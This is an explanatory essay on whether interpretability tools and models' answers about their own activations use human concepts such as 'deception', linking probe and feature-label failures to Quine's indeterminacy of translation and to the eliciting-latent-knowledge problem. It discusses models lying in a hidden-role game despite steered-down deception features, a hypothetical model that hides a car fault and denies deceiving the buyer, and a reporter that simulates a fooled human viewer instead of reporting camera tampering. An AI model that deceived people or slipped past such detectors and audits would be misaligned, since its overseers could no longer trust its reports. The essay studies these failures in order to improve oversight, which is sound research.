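# How to tell whether a language model's answers about its own representations use human concepts

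## What it means to question a model about its representations

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a great deal of text, that writes one word or piece of a word at a time. The input passes through a stack of processing stages called layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each word position, often several thousand of them. This list is called an activation. Nobody can understand an activation by looking at it, and for years researchers studied activations with tools whose output also took an expert to interpret. Newer tools give results in ordinary English. A researcher can ask what a model is representing at some point in a text and get back a sentence such as "the speaker is trying to deceive the buyer".

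How much that helps depends on what "deceive" means in the sentence. The same wording may refer to the cases that people would call deceiving, or to something similar that usually coincides with deceiving but occasionally differs from it.

### Activations, representations and steering

An activation of n numbers is a point in n-dimensional space, or an arrow from the origin to that point. Much research starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a distinction a model draws corresponds to a direction in this space. In the classic example, which Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) retell in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, subtracting the arrow for "man" from the arrow for "king" and adding the arrow for "woman" gives a result close to "queen". They add that the hypothesis holds in many cases but not in all.

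Subtraction is also the simplest way to find a direction. To find one for deception, a researcher records a model's activations while it plays deceptive characters and again while it plays honest ones, averages each group, and takes the difference d between the two averages. The score z · d/‖d‖ then measures how far a new activation z extends along that direction. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) build lie detectors this way in *The Geometry of Lies*. A detector that picks one property out of activations is called a probe. Many researchers fit probes statistically to labelled examples instead of subtracting averages.

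A representation here is a pattern in the activations that tracks some distinction and that the model uses in its computation. A direction that a probe can pick out may not qualify, because the model may not use it. Ronge and colleagues use two similar conditions. The relevant part of the model has to become active when instances of the concept appear in the input, and interfering with that part has to change the concept's role in the output.

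Researchers check the condition about use by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the model's activations while it runs and looking at what it writes. When Ronge and colleagues strengthened a coffee direction in Llama 3.1, an openly available model, it completed the prompt "My favorite drink is" with coffee, whereas the unsteered model had written about margaritas and mojitos. Weakening the same direction changed "100% Arabica coffee" to "100% natural". But the method is sensitive to the choice of layer. In their experiments, it worked best in the middle layers, produced chaotic output in early ones and had little effect in late ones.

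### Three ways of asking

The simplest way to question a model about its representations is to ask it directly what it is thinking about or whether it is trying to mislead you. But models learn from text in which people describe their own thoughts, so they can produce convincing self-descriptions without access to their internal states. Even a correct answer may not depend on such access. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* gives the example of a model that calls itself a transformer-based language model because it learned the phrase in training. The paper gets around this problem by planting a known concept in the model's activations (concept injection) and checking whether the model reports it.

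Another way to question a model about its representations is to use a reader, which is any method that turns an activation into text. The most flexible readers are language models. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained activation oracles, which receive an activation and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" A natural language autoencoder, described in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), instead writes a free description of the activation, and a partner model has to rebuild the activation from that description. Each reader has its own vocabulary. If an oracle learned the word "true" from labelled statements, then "true" in its answers stands for whatever pattern best fitted those labels.

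Researchers can also skip the question and label a piece of the model's internal machinery from the texts that activate it. For this they use a sparse autoencoder, a helper network that rewrites each activation x as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b

Each v is a direction, each f measures how strongly that direction is present, and b is a constant. The entries of the dictionary are called features, and for any given input nearly all the f's are zero. Dictionaries have between 16,384 and 262,144 features (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *DECODE*), so nobody labels them by hand. Instead, a language model is given the texts that activate a feature and writes a label for what they share. Texts containing "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" get the label "mathematics", and texts containing "freind", "adress" and "recieve" get the label "typos".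 A language model then grades the label by using it to predict which other texts will activate the feature. Kim and colleagues object that language models are both writing and grading the labels, with no independent answers to check them against.

### Concept mismatch and its forms

The human sense of a word is the way competent speakers apply it, including in unusual cases. A word's extension is the set of cases it applies to. A word has a shifted sense when its use matches the human sense in common cases but not in others. Concept mismatch occurs when a word in the model's answer has a shifted sense.

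"Deception" is a good test word because its human sense has demanding conditions. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. A poker player who bluffs acts because of what an opponent will come to believe, while a stick insect that fools predators and an opossum that plays dead do not. But people sometimes call camouflage deceptive, so the human sense is itself imprecise, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes the temptation to loosen it further, so that a system without beliefs or intentions could still count as deceiving. Anyone testing for mismatch must first decide which human sense to test against.

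A probe named after a human concept can flag cases that fall outside that concept. Probes for deception often flag fiction and role-play, as *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) recounts from earlier work, even though no competent speaker thinks a novelist is deceiving anyone. They sometimes flag entirely honest replies too.

A feature can be narrower than its label suggests. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) put models into a hidden-role game that rewards lying. Features with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" mostly stayed inactive while the models lied about their roles. Perhaps those features respond to talk about deception but not to the act itself. The results are preliminary, with as few as two trials for some models. In a clearer example, *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a feature labelled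 "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". The feature's activation was zero on a passage about an HTML template, which fits the label, and 135.54 on a passage about the programming language Dart.

Sometimes the word names one property while the activations track another that usually occurs with it. Ronge and colleagues found a feature labeled "references to coffee" that also responds to "coffin", evidently because of the letters. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found something similar in probes for lying. They score a probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a true answer above a false one, where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 is exactly backwards. One published probe scored 0.906 on answers from models that were either being themselves or playing characters such as flat-earthers. The researchers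 then used arithmetic problems with a formatting instruction, where the true answer broke the instruction ("(13)" when the task called for square brackets) and the false answer followed it ("[11]"). The same probe scored 0.032 on these cases because it was ranking answers by whether they followed the instruction.

A single feature can merge two human concepts. Another feature in the coffee study is labeled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", but it is also strongly active on mentions of a photographer's exposure settings. Ronge and colleagues leave open whether the feature combines several concepts or the automatic label doesn't capture what it tracks.

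Conversely, one human concept can be split across several of a model's representations. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examines 722 features that human experts had labelled in two small models, 101 of them as "plural nouns". Some of these are probably the same distinction recurring at successive layers, which is a weak sort of split. But the experts' notes tie some of the features to algebra and others to scientific writing or to the noun's position in the sentence. "Deception" may be split as well. On one set of lies about known facts, Natarajan and colleagues found that a general deception probe scored 0.374 and a probe aimed at dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697. However, they picked the best probe for each data set after seeing the scores, which makes the specialised probes look better.

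Finally, the model may draw a distinction that people have no word for. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) gives the example of the program AlphaGo, which surprised experts with move 37 of a 2016 game of Go. The move may have reflected a general pattern that human players have not yet worked out. A reader that has to describe such a pattern in English will use the closest word, which will be slightly wrong.

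### Lying, confabulation and plain error

An answer can mislead for other reasons, and we can tell them apart by what we would expect from each in a new case. Suppose a model is selling a used car for someone who has told it to hide a fault, and it does. When asked afterwards whether it deceived the buyer, the model says no.

Perhaps the model is lying. The usual definition in this research is that a model lies when it asserts something it believes to be false, and its belief is what it consistently asserts when nothing pushes it to lie. Al Zami and colleagues take this definition from a benchmark called Liars' Bench. If the model is lying, it should answer yes without that pressure, for example when asked about the same sale in a fresh conversation with nothing at stake.

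The model may be confabulating, or producing a fluent statement about its internal state without access to that state. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* requires a genuine report to be grounded, meaning that the description would have been different if the state had been different. A confabulated "no" doesn't meet this requirement, because steering the state should leave the answer unchanged, while an irrelevant change in the question's wording may well change it.

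The model may instead be using the word as people do but have lost track of who knew about the fault. Such mistakes should be scattered and more frequent in long and confusing cases, and most should disappear once someone points out the missed fact.

None of these remedies works if the problem is a mismatch between the model's concept and the human one. Suppose that "deceive", in this model's answers, covers only misleading people against instructions. Asked whether it deceived someone it was told to mislead, the model answers "no", even without pressure and with all the facts available. The answer is also grounded, since it changes with the state it describes. The model gives the same answer in every other case of misleading someone under orders, but readily answers "yes" about lies that nobody asked for. Its departures from ordinary usage follow a rule, and a person who guesses the rule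 can predict its answers in untried cases.

Real cases can be harder to classify because a model may lie and use a word with a shifted meaning in the same answer. The test for lying can also mislead, since a prompt meant to induce a lie can instead appear to change what the model believes, as Smith and colleagues show. "Believe" is a word borrowed from human psychology. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds that attributing beliefs to models can help predict their behavior, but warns against assuming that models form beliefs or respond to evidence as humans do.

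### Why agreement on common cases cannot reveal a mismatch

A shifted sense of a word agrees with the human sense in common cases by definition, so no score on a test made up only of common cases can show which sense a model's answers use. Adding more such cases reduces random error but doesn't help distinguish the two senses, because they agree on every case.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built what may be the smallest working example. A model receives a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the task is to report it truthfully to an ally and to give a rival the opposite. With an ally, "the true bit" and "the answer that the task prescribes" are the same thing on every trial. A probe fitted on ally trials could therefore be a detector of either, and nothing in those trials decides which. With a rival the two are opposites, so the probe's two scores there must add up to one:

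AUROC as a detector of the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC as a detector of truth

Jayabahu compared two such probes on one model. Both had perfect accuracy on held-out ally trials, but on the same rival trials one scored 0.080 as a detector of truth and the other scored 0.986. Probes with perfect accuracy on one kind of case can therefore behave in nearly opposite ways on another. The experiment used a toy game with the secret written into the prompt, so it can't show how often this happens in practice.

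Something similar happens with realistic material. In one part of Liars' Bench, models are asked whether they know the answer to a hazardous question, and nearly every lie is a denial of knowledge. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge, without looking at any activation, separates lies from honest replies with a score of 0.916. When Al Zami and colleagues kept only the replies "I do not know the answer.", some false and some honest, the directions they had built from role-play did no better than random directions on Llama, though one of them did on Mistral. The grading of feature labels has the same problem. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a label that covers every "stop" still earned a high grade.

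A minimal pair, two cases that differ in only one respect, helps when it is chosen so that the answer depends on which of the rival senses is meant. The bracketed sums are an example. But someone has to think of the rival first. Von Klinski and colleagues tested for three properties that a probe might track instead of truth. On the model Gemma 4, one existing probe passed all three tests almost perfectly, but it scored 0.171 when true and false answers both appeared under the same role-play instruction. It was presumably tracking some other property that nobody had listed.

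### What depends on the answer

Anthropic has already used answers of this kind, produced by natural language autoencoders, in its pre-deployment audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Because the descriptions sometimes contain invented details, its researchers look for recurring themes and try to confirm findings by independent methods. These checks guard well against confabulation but less well against mismatch, since two methods that learned a word from similar examples may both use it in the same shifted sense, and their results would then agree.

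If an auditor reads "no sign of deception" but the word actually tracks disobedience, a model that misleads customers on its operator's instructions will pass. If the word is so broad that it covers fiction, the detector will flag every short story, and staff will soon stop checking the flags. Developers could also use a deception detector during training, an application that Smith and colleagues mention. If the detector's sense of "deception" differed from ours, training would remove whatever the detector responds to and leave other deception in place.

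Controlling a model through steering has the same problem. When DeLeeuw and colleagues turned features with deception labels all the way down, the model still lied about its role in the game. Doing the same with a feature labelled for bananas did remove bananas from the model's output.

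## Quine's argument that translation is indeterminate, and the replies

The shifted senses described so far all differ from the human sense in some case that a test could present. In *Word and Object*, however, the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine (1960) argued that two translations of a language could fit everything its speakers would say in any circumstances and still contradict each other. If he is right, some questions about what a model's words mean have no answer. He made his case with an imaginary example of fieldwork.

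### Radical translation

Quine uses the term "radical translation" for translating the language of a people whom no outsider has met, with no interpreter and no related language. The linguist's only evidence is what reaches the speakers' senses and what they visibly do. A translator of Frisian into English can also rely on words that look alike, and a translator of Hungarian can rely on equivalents that developed over centuries of shared culture. In Quine's example, a rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess.

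To test the guess, the linguist has to ask "Gavagai?" in many situations and note whether speakers agree. Their unprompted remarks are not enough. Suppose the language has one sentence that means "Animal" and another that means "Rabbit". A speaker who volunteers "Rabbit" does not show that they would also have accepted "Animal". Asking requires the linguist to recognise yes and no, and gestures are a poor guide. Quine suggests repeating speakers' own remarks back to them, because the most usual response is probably "yes".

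The questioning samples what Quine calls the stimulus meaning of a sentence, which consists of the class of stimulations that would prompt the speaker to agree and the class that would prompt disagreement. A stimulation s belongs to the first class if the speaker would say no after some other stimulation s′, and then yes when given s and asked again. The change of answer shows that s prompted the yes. Stimulations here are patterns of light reaching the eye, because a convincing fake rabbit would prompt the same "yes" as a real one.

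Speakers will rarely agree to "Gavagai?" in exactly the situations where the linguist would agree to "Rabbit?". For example, a local fly may be found mostly near rabbits. Speakers who see the fly above moving grass will agree to "Gavagai?", while the linguist, who has never heard of the fly, sees only grass. Quine denies that anyone can, in general, separate what these people know about rabbits from what their word means. Asking different people at different times filters out what only one person knows, but not what the whole community knows. The same difficulty arises with a model that never applies "deceive" to advertising. It may use the word differently than we do, or it may treat advertisements as claims that nobody takes literally.

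The linguist therefore settles for a close match, which is enough to translate a fair amount. The linguist can translate sentences about what is in plain view, with the normal risk of error, and can also translate some logical words. An expression means "not" if adding it to any short sentence turns agreement into disagreement and disagreement into agreement. The linguist can also recognise sentences that people accept whatever happens, and can find pairs of sentences that have the same stimulus meaning for one speaker.

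### Where the evidence runs out

So far "Gavagai" has been a one-word sentence. A dictionary also needs an entry for "gavagai" as a term, a word that applies to things. The obvious entry is "rabbit", but the term might instead apply to rabbit stages, which are brief slices of a rabbit's life, or to undetached parts of rabbits. It might also name the scattered object that all rabbits make up together, or the abstract property of rabbithood. Speakers would agree to the sentence "Gavagai" in exactly the same situations on all these readings.

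Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a stage of it and at some of its parts. The linguist would have to ask something like "Is this the same gavagai as that?", which requires a translation of "is the same as". Suppose the linguist tries a candidate expression while pointing to one rabbit at two different moments, and speakers say yes. If the expression means "is the same as", gavagais are rabbits rather than stages, because the linguist pointed to two different stages. But if it means "is a stage of the same animal as", gavagais can be stages and speakers would still say yes.

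The linguist has to decide how to divide speech into words and which English words to match them with. Quine calls these decisions analytical hypotheses. They must fit everything that questioning can establish, but they go well beyond it, because they yield a translation for every possible sentence, including countless sentences that no observable situation would prompt anyone to accept or reject. He concludes that two translation manuals, each a complete set of these hypotheses, could fit all the speakers' dispositions to speak and still give incompatible translations of many sentences.

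Quine never produced such a pair of translation manuals. He says that writing a second manual for a known language would mean repeating the whole labor of translating it. He bases his argument instead on how few sentences can be checked directly. Evans and others later focused their replies on the missing example.

The argument also applies between speakers of the same language. We normally assume that other speakers mean what we would mean by the same words, and this works with very few adjustments. But a perverse interpreter could assign strange meanings to some of a neighbor's words, compensate in how they interpret the rest of what the neighbor says, and never hear a remark that refuted the interpretation.

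### Proxy functions

In "Ontological Relativity" (1968), Quine moved from rabbit stages to a more general device, the proxy function. Reynolds, in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, calls the argument based on it Quine's favorite. A proxy function f assigns each object in the universe another object, its proxy, and no two objects share a proxy. We can then reinterpret a language by letting every name refer to the proxy of its old bearer and every predicate apply to the proxies of the things it used to apply to.

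An imaginary world contains only a rabbit called Flo, a dog called Rex and a cat called Tom. Flo and Tom are white, and Rex chases Flo. Rex is Flo's proxy, Tom is Rex's proxy, and Flo is Tom's proxy.

| Expression | Ordinary reading | Proxy reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Flo" | Flo | Rex |
| "Rex" | Rex | Tom |
| "Tom" | Tom | Flo |
| "is white" | Flo, Tom | Rex, Flo |
| "chases" | Rex chases Flo | the pair Tom, Rex |

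On the proxy reading, "Flo is white" is about Rex, and it is true because Rex is among the things to which "is white" now applies. "Rex is white" was false, and it stays false, because it is now about Tom, who is not among them. "Rex chases Flo" stays true as well. In general, for any object a and any predicate with extension F,

a is in F if and only if f(a) is in f(F)

Words such as "not", "and" and "something" build longer sentences out of these simple ones, so every sentence keeps its truth value. No speaker's agreement to any sentence can favor one column over the other. (The two halves of a natural language autoencoder could swap words in the same way and rebuild activations just as well.)

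### Uncertainty that tests can remove

Quine insists that he is not describing ordinary uncertainty. The linguist who matches the sentence "Gavagai" with "There's a rabbit" may be wrong, but the guess concerns something definite, since the two stimulus meanings either roughly agree or do not. Between rabbits and rabbit stages there is not even "an objective matter to be right or wrong about". The first situation is underdetermination, where the evidence so far fits several meanings and more evidence could decide between them. The second is indeterminacy, where no possible evidence would decide because there is no further fact. (His own vocabulary can confuse matters, because he also calls theories "under-determined" when even all possible evidence would leave a choice.)

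Writers who apply Quine's argument to AI often confuse indeterminacy with underdetermination. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, discusses an image classifier that came to equate snowy landscapes with wolves because every wolf in its training pictures stood in snow. He compares its position to that of Quine's linguist. But testing the classifier on a picture of a wolf on grass and a picture of an empty snowfield would show whether its label tracks wolves or snow. The label was therefore underdetermined until somebody tried such pictures, but not indeterminate.

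Quine gives a similar example of islanders who reportedly call pelicans their half-brothers. They have a short sentence that they agree to on seeing either a half-brother or a pelican, and presumably no equally short one for half-brothers alone. English has a short sentence for half-brothers alone, but not for both together. Quine regards this as a real difference that an observer can establish without any analytical hypotheses. The shifted sense of "deceive" that excludes misleading people under orders is a difference of this kind. A question about a salesman who lies on his employer's orders would reveal it, and the argument for indeterminacy does not rule out such a test.

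Nobody can see deception at a glance, though, so the questioner has to describe the case in words. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had proposed studying meaning this way, by describing imaginary circumstances to speakers and asking whether the word would apply. As Quine points out, only someone who already shares enough language with the speaker to ask the question can use this method, and the descriptions have to avoid the word under study. Questioning a language model is a case of Carnap's method. If "mislead" and "instructed" had shifted in meaning along with "deceive", the model's answers might look normal.

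### Trying to write the rival manual

In "Identity and Predication" (1975), the philosopher Gareth Evans tried to work out Quine's rival readings in detail and found that they failed. Williams (2007), in *Gavagai again*, sets out the main difficulty. If "rabbit" applies to undetached rabbit parts, we also need to say what "white" applies to. If it applies to all and only white things, then "white rabbit" wrongly applies to the white foot of a brown rabbit, because the foot is a white rabbit part. If it applies only to parts of white rabbits, the reading works for "white rabbit" but not for "white house". And if it applies to the parts of any white thing, the first problem returns, because the brown rabbit's white foot is itself a white thing and counts as part of itself.

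Jerry Fodor added a simpler case. A rabbit's ear is an undetached part of a rabbit, so on the parts reading "rabbit" applies to it, and "ear" surely does too. That would make "Something is both a rabbit and an ear" true, but no speaker would accept that sentence.

Evans also thought that the stage reading would get tense wrong. Either a predicate that held of one stage of a rabbit would hold of all its stages at every time, or "a rabbit was running" could come out true when the rabbit no longer exists. Williams thinks that earlier authors had rebutted these specific arguments, and he adds a systematic semantics for each reading, which neither side had provided. For the stage reading, he borrows from metaphysicians who hold that ordinary objects really are momentary stages. On their view, a stage "was running" if an earlier counterpart stage is running. His parts reading uses location operators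 in a similar way.

These constructions cover only a fragment of English, though a rich one, and Williams does not believe that anyone can prove the readings equivalent sentence by sentence, as one can with proxy functions. The gavagai argument is weaker than the proxy argument in that respect, but it holds up better against the view, common among philosophers, that a word can refer only to things that have the right causal connection to its use. Proxy readings plainly violate this condition, because talk of Flo has no special connection to Rex. But whenever a rabbit causes someone to say "rabbit", a stage of the rabbit and several of its parts are involved too.

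Evans's more basic complaint was that Quine ignored simplicity. A theory on which "rabbit" applies to rabbits is much simpler than one that needs counterparts and special operators. Quine had anticipated something like this objection. He says that linguists prefer short translations for whole, conspicuous objects, and that the preference is harmless unless someone mistakes it for a law about how speakers behave. So the two disagree about whether simplicity is evidence about the speaker or only a convenience for the translator.

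### Charity, naturalness and the historical record

Donald Davidson reworked the project in the 1970s under the name radical interpretation. His interpreter starts from which sentences a speaker holds true and in what circumstances. Which sentences people hold true depends on both what they mean and what they believe, so the interpreter has to make assumptions about one to work out the other. Davidson's solution was the principle of charity, under which the interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly right by the interpreter's own standards. Quine already had a modest version of this principle. He thought that when people seem to say something startlingly false, bad translation is a likelier explanation than silliness. For example, if someone answers a question with "yes and no", we assume that they are taking the question in two senses.

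Davidson also had the interpreter read our own logic, including "same" and "every", into the language from the outset. That removes much of the freedom that rival manuals depend on, but the interpreter has chosen this reading, and a defender of Quine will say that the choice is arbitrary. Charity cannot rule out proxy functions, because they leave the truth value of every sentence unchanged. Davidson accepted this and was not much bothered. He compared rival interpretations to temperatures in Fahrenheit and Celsius, which use different numbers to record the same facts. Even Quine grants that two manuals that fit all behavior are in a sense equivalent as wholes, and that the conflict appears only when we compare single sentences.

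The principle of charity can mislead someone auditing a model. In the earlier example, a model hid the fault in a used car and then denied deceiving the buyer. An interpreter who assumes that the denial is sincere and mostly right will conclude that the model uses "deceive" in a different sense from ours, but the model may be lying.

Davidson's "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974) attacks the idea that two languages might divide up the world so differently that neither could be translated into the other. If we could translate nothing that someone said, we would have no reason to regard the sounds as speech. If we can translate most of it, we may attribute the remaining oddities to different concepts or to different beliefs, and no fact sharply separates these two explanations. On this view, we can tell that one word's sense has shifted only by relying on agreement about many other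 words, as Carnap's method also requires.

David Lewis thought that the world itself narrows the choice of interpretation, because some properties are more natural than others, in that they mark real similarities. Being green is more natural than being "grue", which means green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Lewis argued in papers of 1983 and 1984 that, among the interpretations that fit a speaker's usage, the correct one assigns the more natural referents. This counts heavily against proxy readings, under which "is white" in the small world above would apply to a white rabbit and to a dog that is not white. It counts less clearly against rabbit stages. Lewis's reply depends on whether naturalness helps determine what words mean or only reflects which translations seem sensible to us. A preference for natural meanings can mislead us when we label a model's features.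 "References to coffee" is a far more natural category than "coffee and also coffins", but the second describes the feature better.

In a short 1981 paper, Ian Hacking asked whether there had ever been a radical mistranslation. He checked travelers' tales of such mistakes and found that they were unfounded. In the best-known tale, Captain Cook's party asked an Aboriginal Australian what a strange animal was called and wrote down "kangaroo", which supposedly meant "I don't know". But in Guugu Yimidhirr, the language of the people Cook met, *gangurru* is the name of a kind of kangaroo.

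This is reassuring about ordinary underdetermination between people. It isn't evidence against indeterminacy, because on Quine's account a translator who writes "rabbit" for a word that might apply to rabbit stages has made no mistake for a historian to catch. Researchers and language models also have less in common than people meeting for the first time, who share eyes, bodies and an interest in animals. The lie detector that actually ranked answers by whether they followed a formatting instruction looks like the kind of mistranslation Hacking could not find.

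### Learning a word with unlimited alternatives

Children learn tens of thousands of words, though each could in principle mean any of infinitely many things. Psychologists often call the question of how they do this Quine's problem. In *Word learning under infinite uncertainty*, Blythe, Smith and Smith (2014) doubt that Quine had this problem in mind, but they show that it has a solution.

Their learner hears a word again and again. Each occasion suggests the true meaning along with some of the wrong ones, and the learner discards any candidate that fails to come up. Number the wrong meanings 1, 2, 3 and so on, from most to least plausible, and let aₘ be the chance that meaning m comes up on a given occasion. If meanings come up independently, meaning m survives t occasions with probability aₘᵗ. The chance that the learner has by then eliminated every wrong meaning is

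L(t) = (1 − a₁ᵗ)(1 − a₂ᵗ)(1 − a₃ᵗ)…

The learner can reach any level of confidence short of certainty in finite time if the sum a₁ᵗ + a₂ᵗ + a₃ᵗ + … shrinks to zero as t grows.

The ranking can be very weak. Blythe and colleagues simulated the case aₘ = 0.99/m^0.01, in which plausibility hardly falls from one meaning to the next. Of about 16.8 million available meanings, some 14 million come up on each occasion. The slowest learners still need no longer than they would with a handful of alternatives, because the single most plausible rival causes nearly all the delay. All but a fraction ε of learners know the word after roughly ln ε / ln 0.99 occasions, or about 690 occasions for 999 learners in a thousand. The true meaning can even be absent on some occasions, as long as it comes up more often than any rival.

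However, the proof assumes that the learner sometimes doesn't consider each wrong meaning. Undetached rabbit parts are present whenever a rabbit is, so no situation can exclude them, and the learner can rule them out only by sometimes not thinking of them. Blythe and colleagues accept this as Quine's real point. Their result explains how learners who find the same meanings plausible come to agree, but it leaves open whether there is a fact about which meaning is correct. It also suggests how a shifted sense could arise in a model. If training makes "follows the instruction" come up more reliably than "is true", the same procedure will select the wrong meaning.

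### When the interpreter can see inside

Quine's interpreter works by watching and listening. Quine says that looking into the speaker's head "would be inappropriate even if feasible", because the linguist is studying the usage a community shares, not one person's neural wiring. He also considers a bilingual whose brain is in the same state for a sentence and for its translation. He thinks this shows only that this bilingual has a private translation manual in the nerves. Another bilingual could have an incompatible manual and speak both languages in just the same way. An activation oracle is in the bilingual's position, because its answers reflect the way of matching activations to English that it learned in training, and an oracle trained differently might have learned a different one.

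Lewis allowed the interpreter more evidence. In a 1974 reply to Davidson, he imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings from them. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) describes research on AI systems as a third version of the project. The interpreter starts from the computational facts, such as a network's weights, activations and training history, together with relevant facts about its environment. Researchers have nearly all of the computational facts about a neural network, whereas Lewis only imagined having the physical facts about Karl.

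Chalmers wants them to recover propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing or wanting that something is so. A list of active concepts is not enough, since "kill" and "humans" could both be active in a system that represents "Don't kill humans". His long-term goal is a thought log, a running record of a system's beliefs and goals. The entries would presumably be in English, at least where English has the words, so the question of what those words mean comes up again.

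Two principles connect internal states with what they represent. One is that a state represents whatever it carries information about, which is roughly what a probe measures. The other is that a state represents whatever it leads the system to deal with, which researchers test by intervening on the state. Chalmers cites a case in which researchers trained a network on the board game Othello and found activations that tracked which squares held black or white pieces. When they changed the activation for a black piece on one square to the one for a white piece, the network's next moves suited the altered board. Chalmers expects a full theory to need both principles, and notes that theories based on use alone often leave many indeterminacies.

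Suppose a model uses the word "gavagai" and researchers can read and alter its activations. They could rule out readings that cover different cases than "rabbit" does, such as "rabbit or hare". Behavioral tests could rule these out too, but someone has to think of a rival reading before testing it. Checking what else activates the representation helps researchers find rivals and choose which cases to test.

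They could also exclude some readings that behavior leaves open. Evans's later paper "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge" (1981) suggests how. It describes a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine to make a hundred sentences. A speaker might have learned the meaning of each sentence separately, or learned twenty word meanings and a rule for combining them, and would talk the same either way. But in the second case, losing one word's meaning would disrupt all ten sentences that contain it. Researchers can cause this kind of damage deliberately in a model. If "gavagai" meant "rabbit part" because the model combined a representation of rabbits with a representation of parts, disabling the representation of parts should disrupt the model's use of the word. If it doesn't, that version of the parts reading is wrong. Simplicity is then more than a translator's preference, because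 the simpler theory predicts something about the model's internal workings.

If causes help to fix reference, then knowing what causes an activation also provides evidence against proxy readings. Nothing about Rex makes the activation for "Flo" appear, which is a reason not to read it as referring to Rex. Some defenders of the proxy argument reply that the word "cause" can be reinterpreted too. Williams calls this move notorious, and it would undermine any theory of reference.

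Similarity of structure is weaker evidence of shared concepts than causal connection is. Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, use the gavagai argument to show that fluent English from ChatGPT does not establish shared concepts. They propose judging mutual understanding by shared conceptual structure. But a proxy function preserves structure perfectly, so an interpreter could assign different referents to two systems' representations even if their patterns of similarity matched. Rane and colleagues also warn that similar representations do not guarantee human-like concepts. Their examples of failure are the wolves in the snow and a self-driving car that had no category for pedestrians outside crosswalks. Both are cases of ordinary underdetermination, which more varied cases would have exposed.

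Internals alone may not fully determine what a word refers to. In a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam that Chalmers discusses, a distant planet has a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical makeup. A person there could be internally identical to one of us, yet their word "water" would refer to a different substance. If the same holds for models, an interpreter has to know where the training text came from as well as what the network computes. Chalmers suggests that interpreting the word as "the clear liquid around here" would often be good enough.

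Only systematic readings of the kind Williams constructs survive all this. Suppose researchers find that the model stores one record for each rabbit in a story and updates it from sentence to sentence. Each record seems to represent a lasting animal, but a defender of the stage reading can describe it as a list of stages linked by the counterpart relation, and will predict the same result for every intervention. Someone who prefers undetached parts can redescribe the record too, as long as the part reading can account for white feet and ears. An auditor can accept this, because nothing the model does would depend on which description is right.

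## Arguments about model concepts that have no human counterpart

English has a phrase for every rival sense discussed so far, even "undetached rabbit part". But the closest English word for a distinction found only in a model will be slightly wrong. The people who train a reader may not notice the error, because they can check its answers only in situations they understand.

### A reporter that translates and one that simulates

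*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault, where an AI system protects a diamond by operating the vault's machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, takes recent camera footage and a possible plan, and predicts what the camera will show if the system follows that plan. People rate the predicted footage, and the system follows plans with good ratings. But a plan that tampers with the camera can also get a good rating. The predictor's calculations must reflect the tampering somewhere, or it would predict the wrong footage.

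To extract this information, the developers add a second output, the reporter, and train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" from the predictor's internal calculations. People supply the correct answers, so the training scenes have to be simple enough for them to be sure what happened.

Training could produce either of two reporters. The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human concepts. If the predictor's variables record what is at each point in space, the translator finds the point with the diamond and checks whether it is on the pedestal. The human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted footage would conclude. That person is right about the training scenes, so the two reporters give the same answers and score equally well. If people mislabel some scenes, the simulator scores better because it copies their mistakes.

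The two reporters give different answers only when a plan would fool a human viewer. In the simulator's answers, "the diamond is on the pedestal" means roughly "a person watching would think the diamond is on the pedestal".

Christiano and colleagues propose remedies and then try to defeat each one. Someone could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the scene. But a model that simulates a more thorough viewer, who checks for every trick a person could think of, would also label those scenes correctly. AI assistants could teach people enough science to label harder scenes, but training may discover facts more easily than anyone can turn them into lessons. People could also adopt whatever model of the world predicts best. In the worst case, that model has no variables for diamonds or robbers, so people using it could label only the footage itself. Christiano and colleagues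 call this an ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of categories someone uses to describe the world.

Another approach is to penalize complexity, which favors the translator only while it is simpler than the simulator. The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator needs only a mapping from the predictor's variables to ours. That mapping grows as the predictor's variables become less like ours. Counting the people in a room is fairly easy from a description in terms of solid objects, but it takes more and more steps from molecules, atoms or fields. The simulator's size stays the same, so at some point it becomes the simpler of the two and the penalty favors it. An ontology mismatch therefore makes translation harder and also makes training more likely to produce a simulator.

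The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* consider a different fix, rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. A simulator could defeat it by using the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness to pick one of the scenes a viewer would find plausible.

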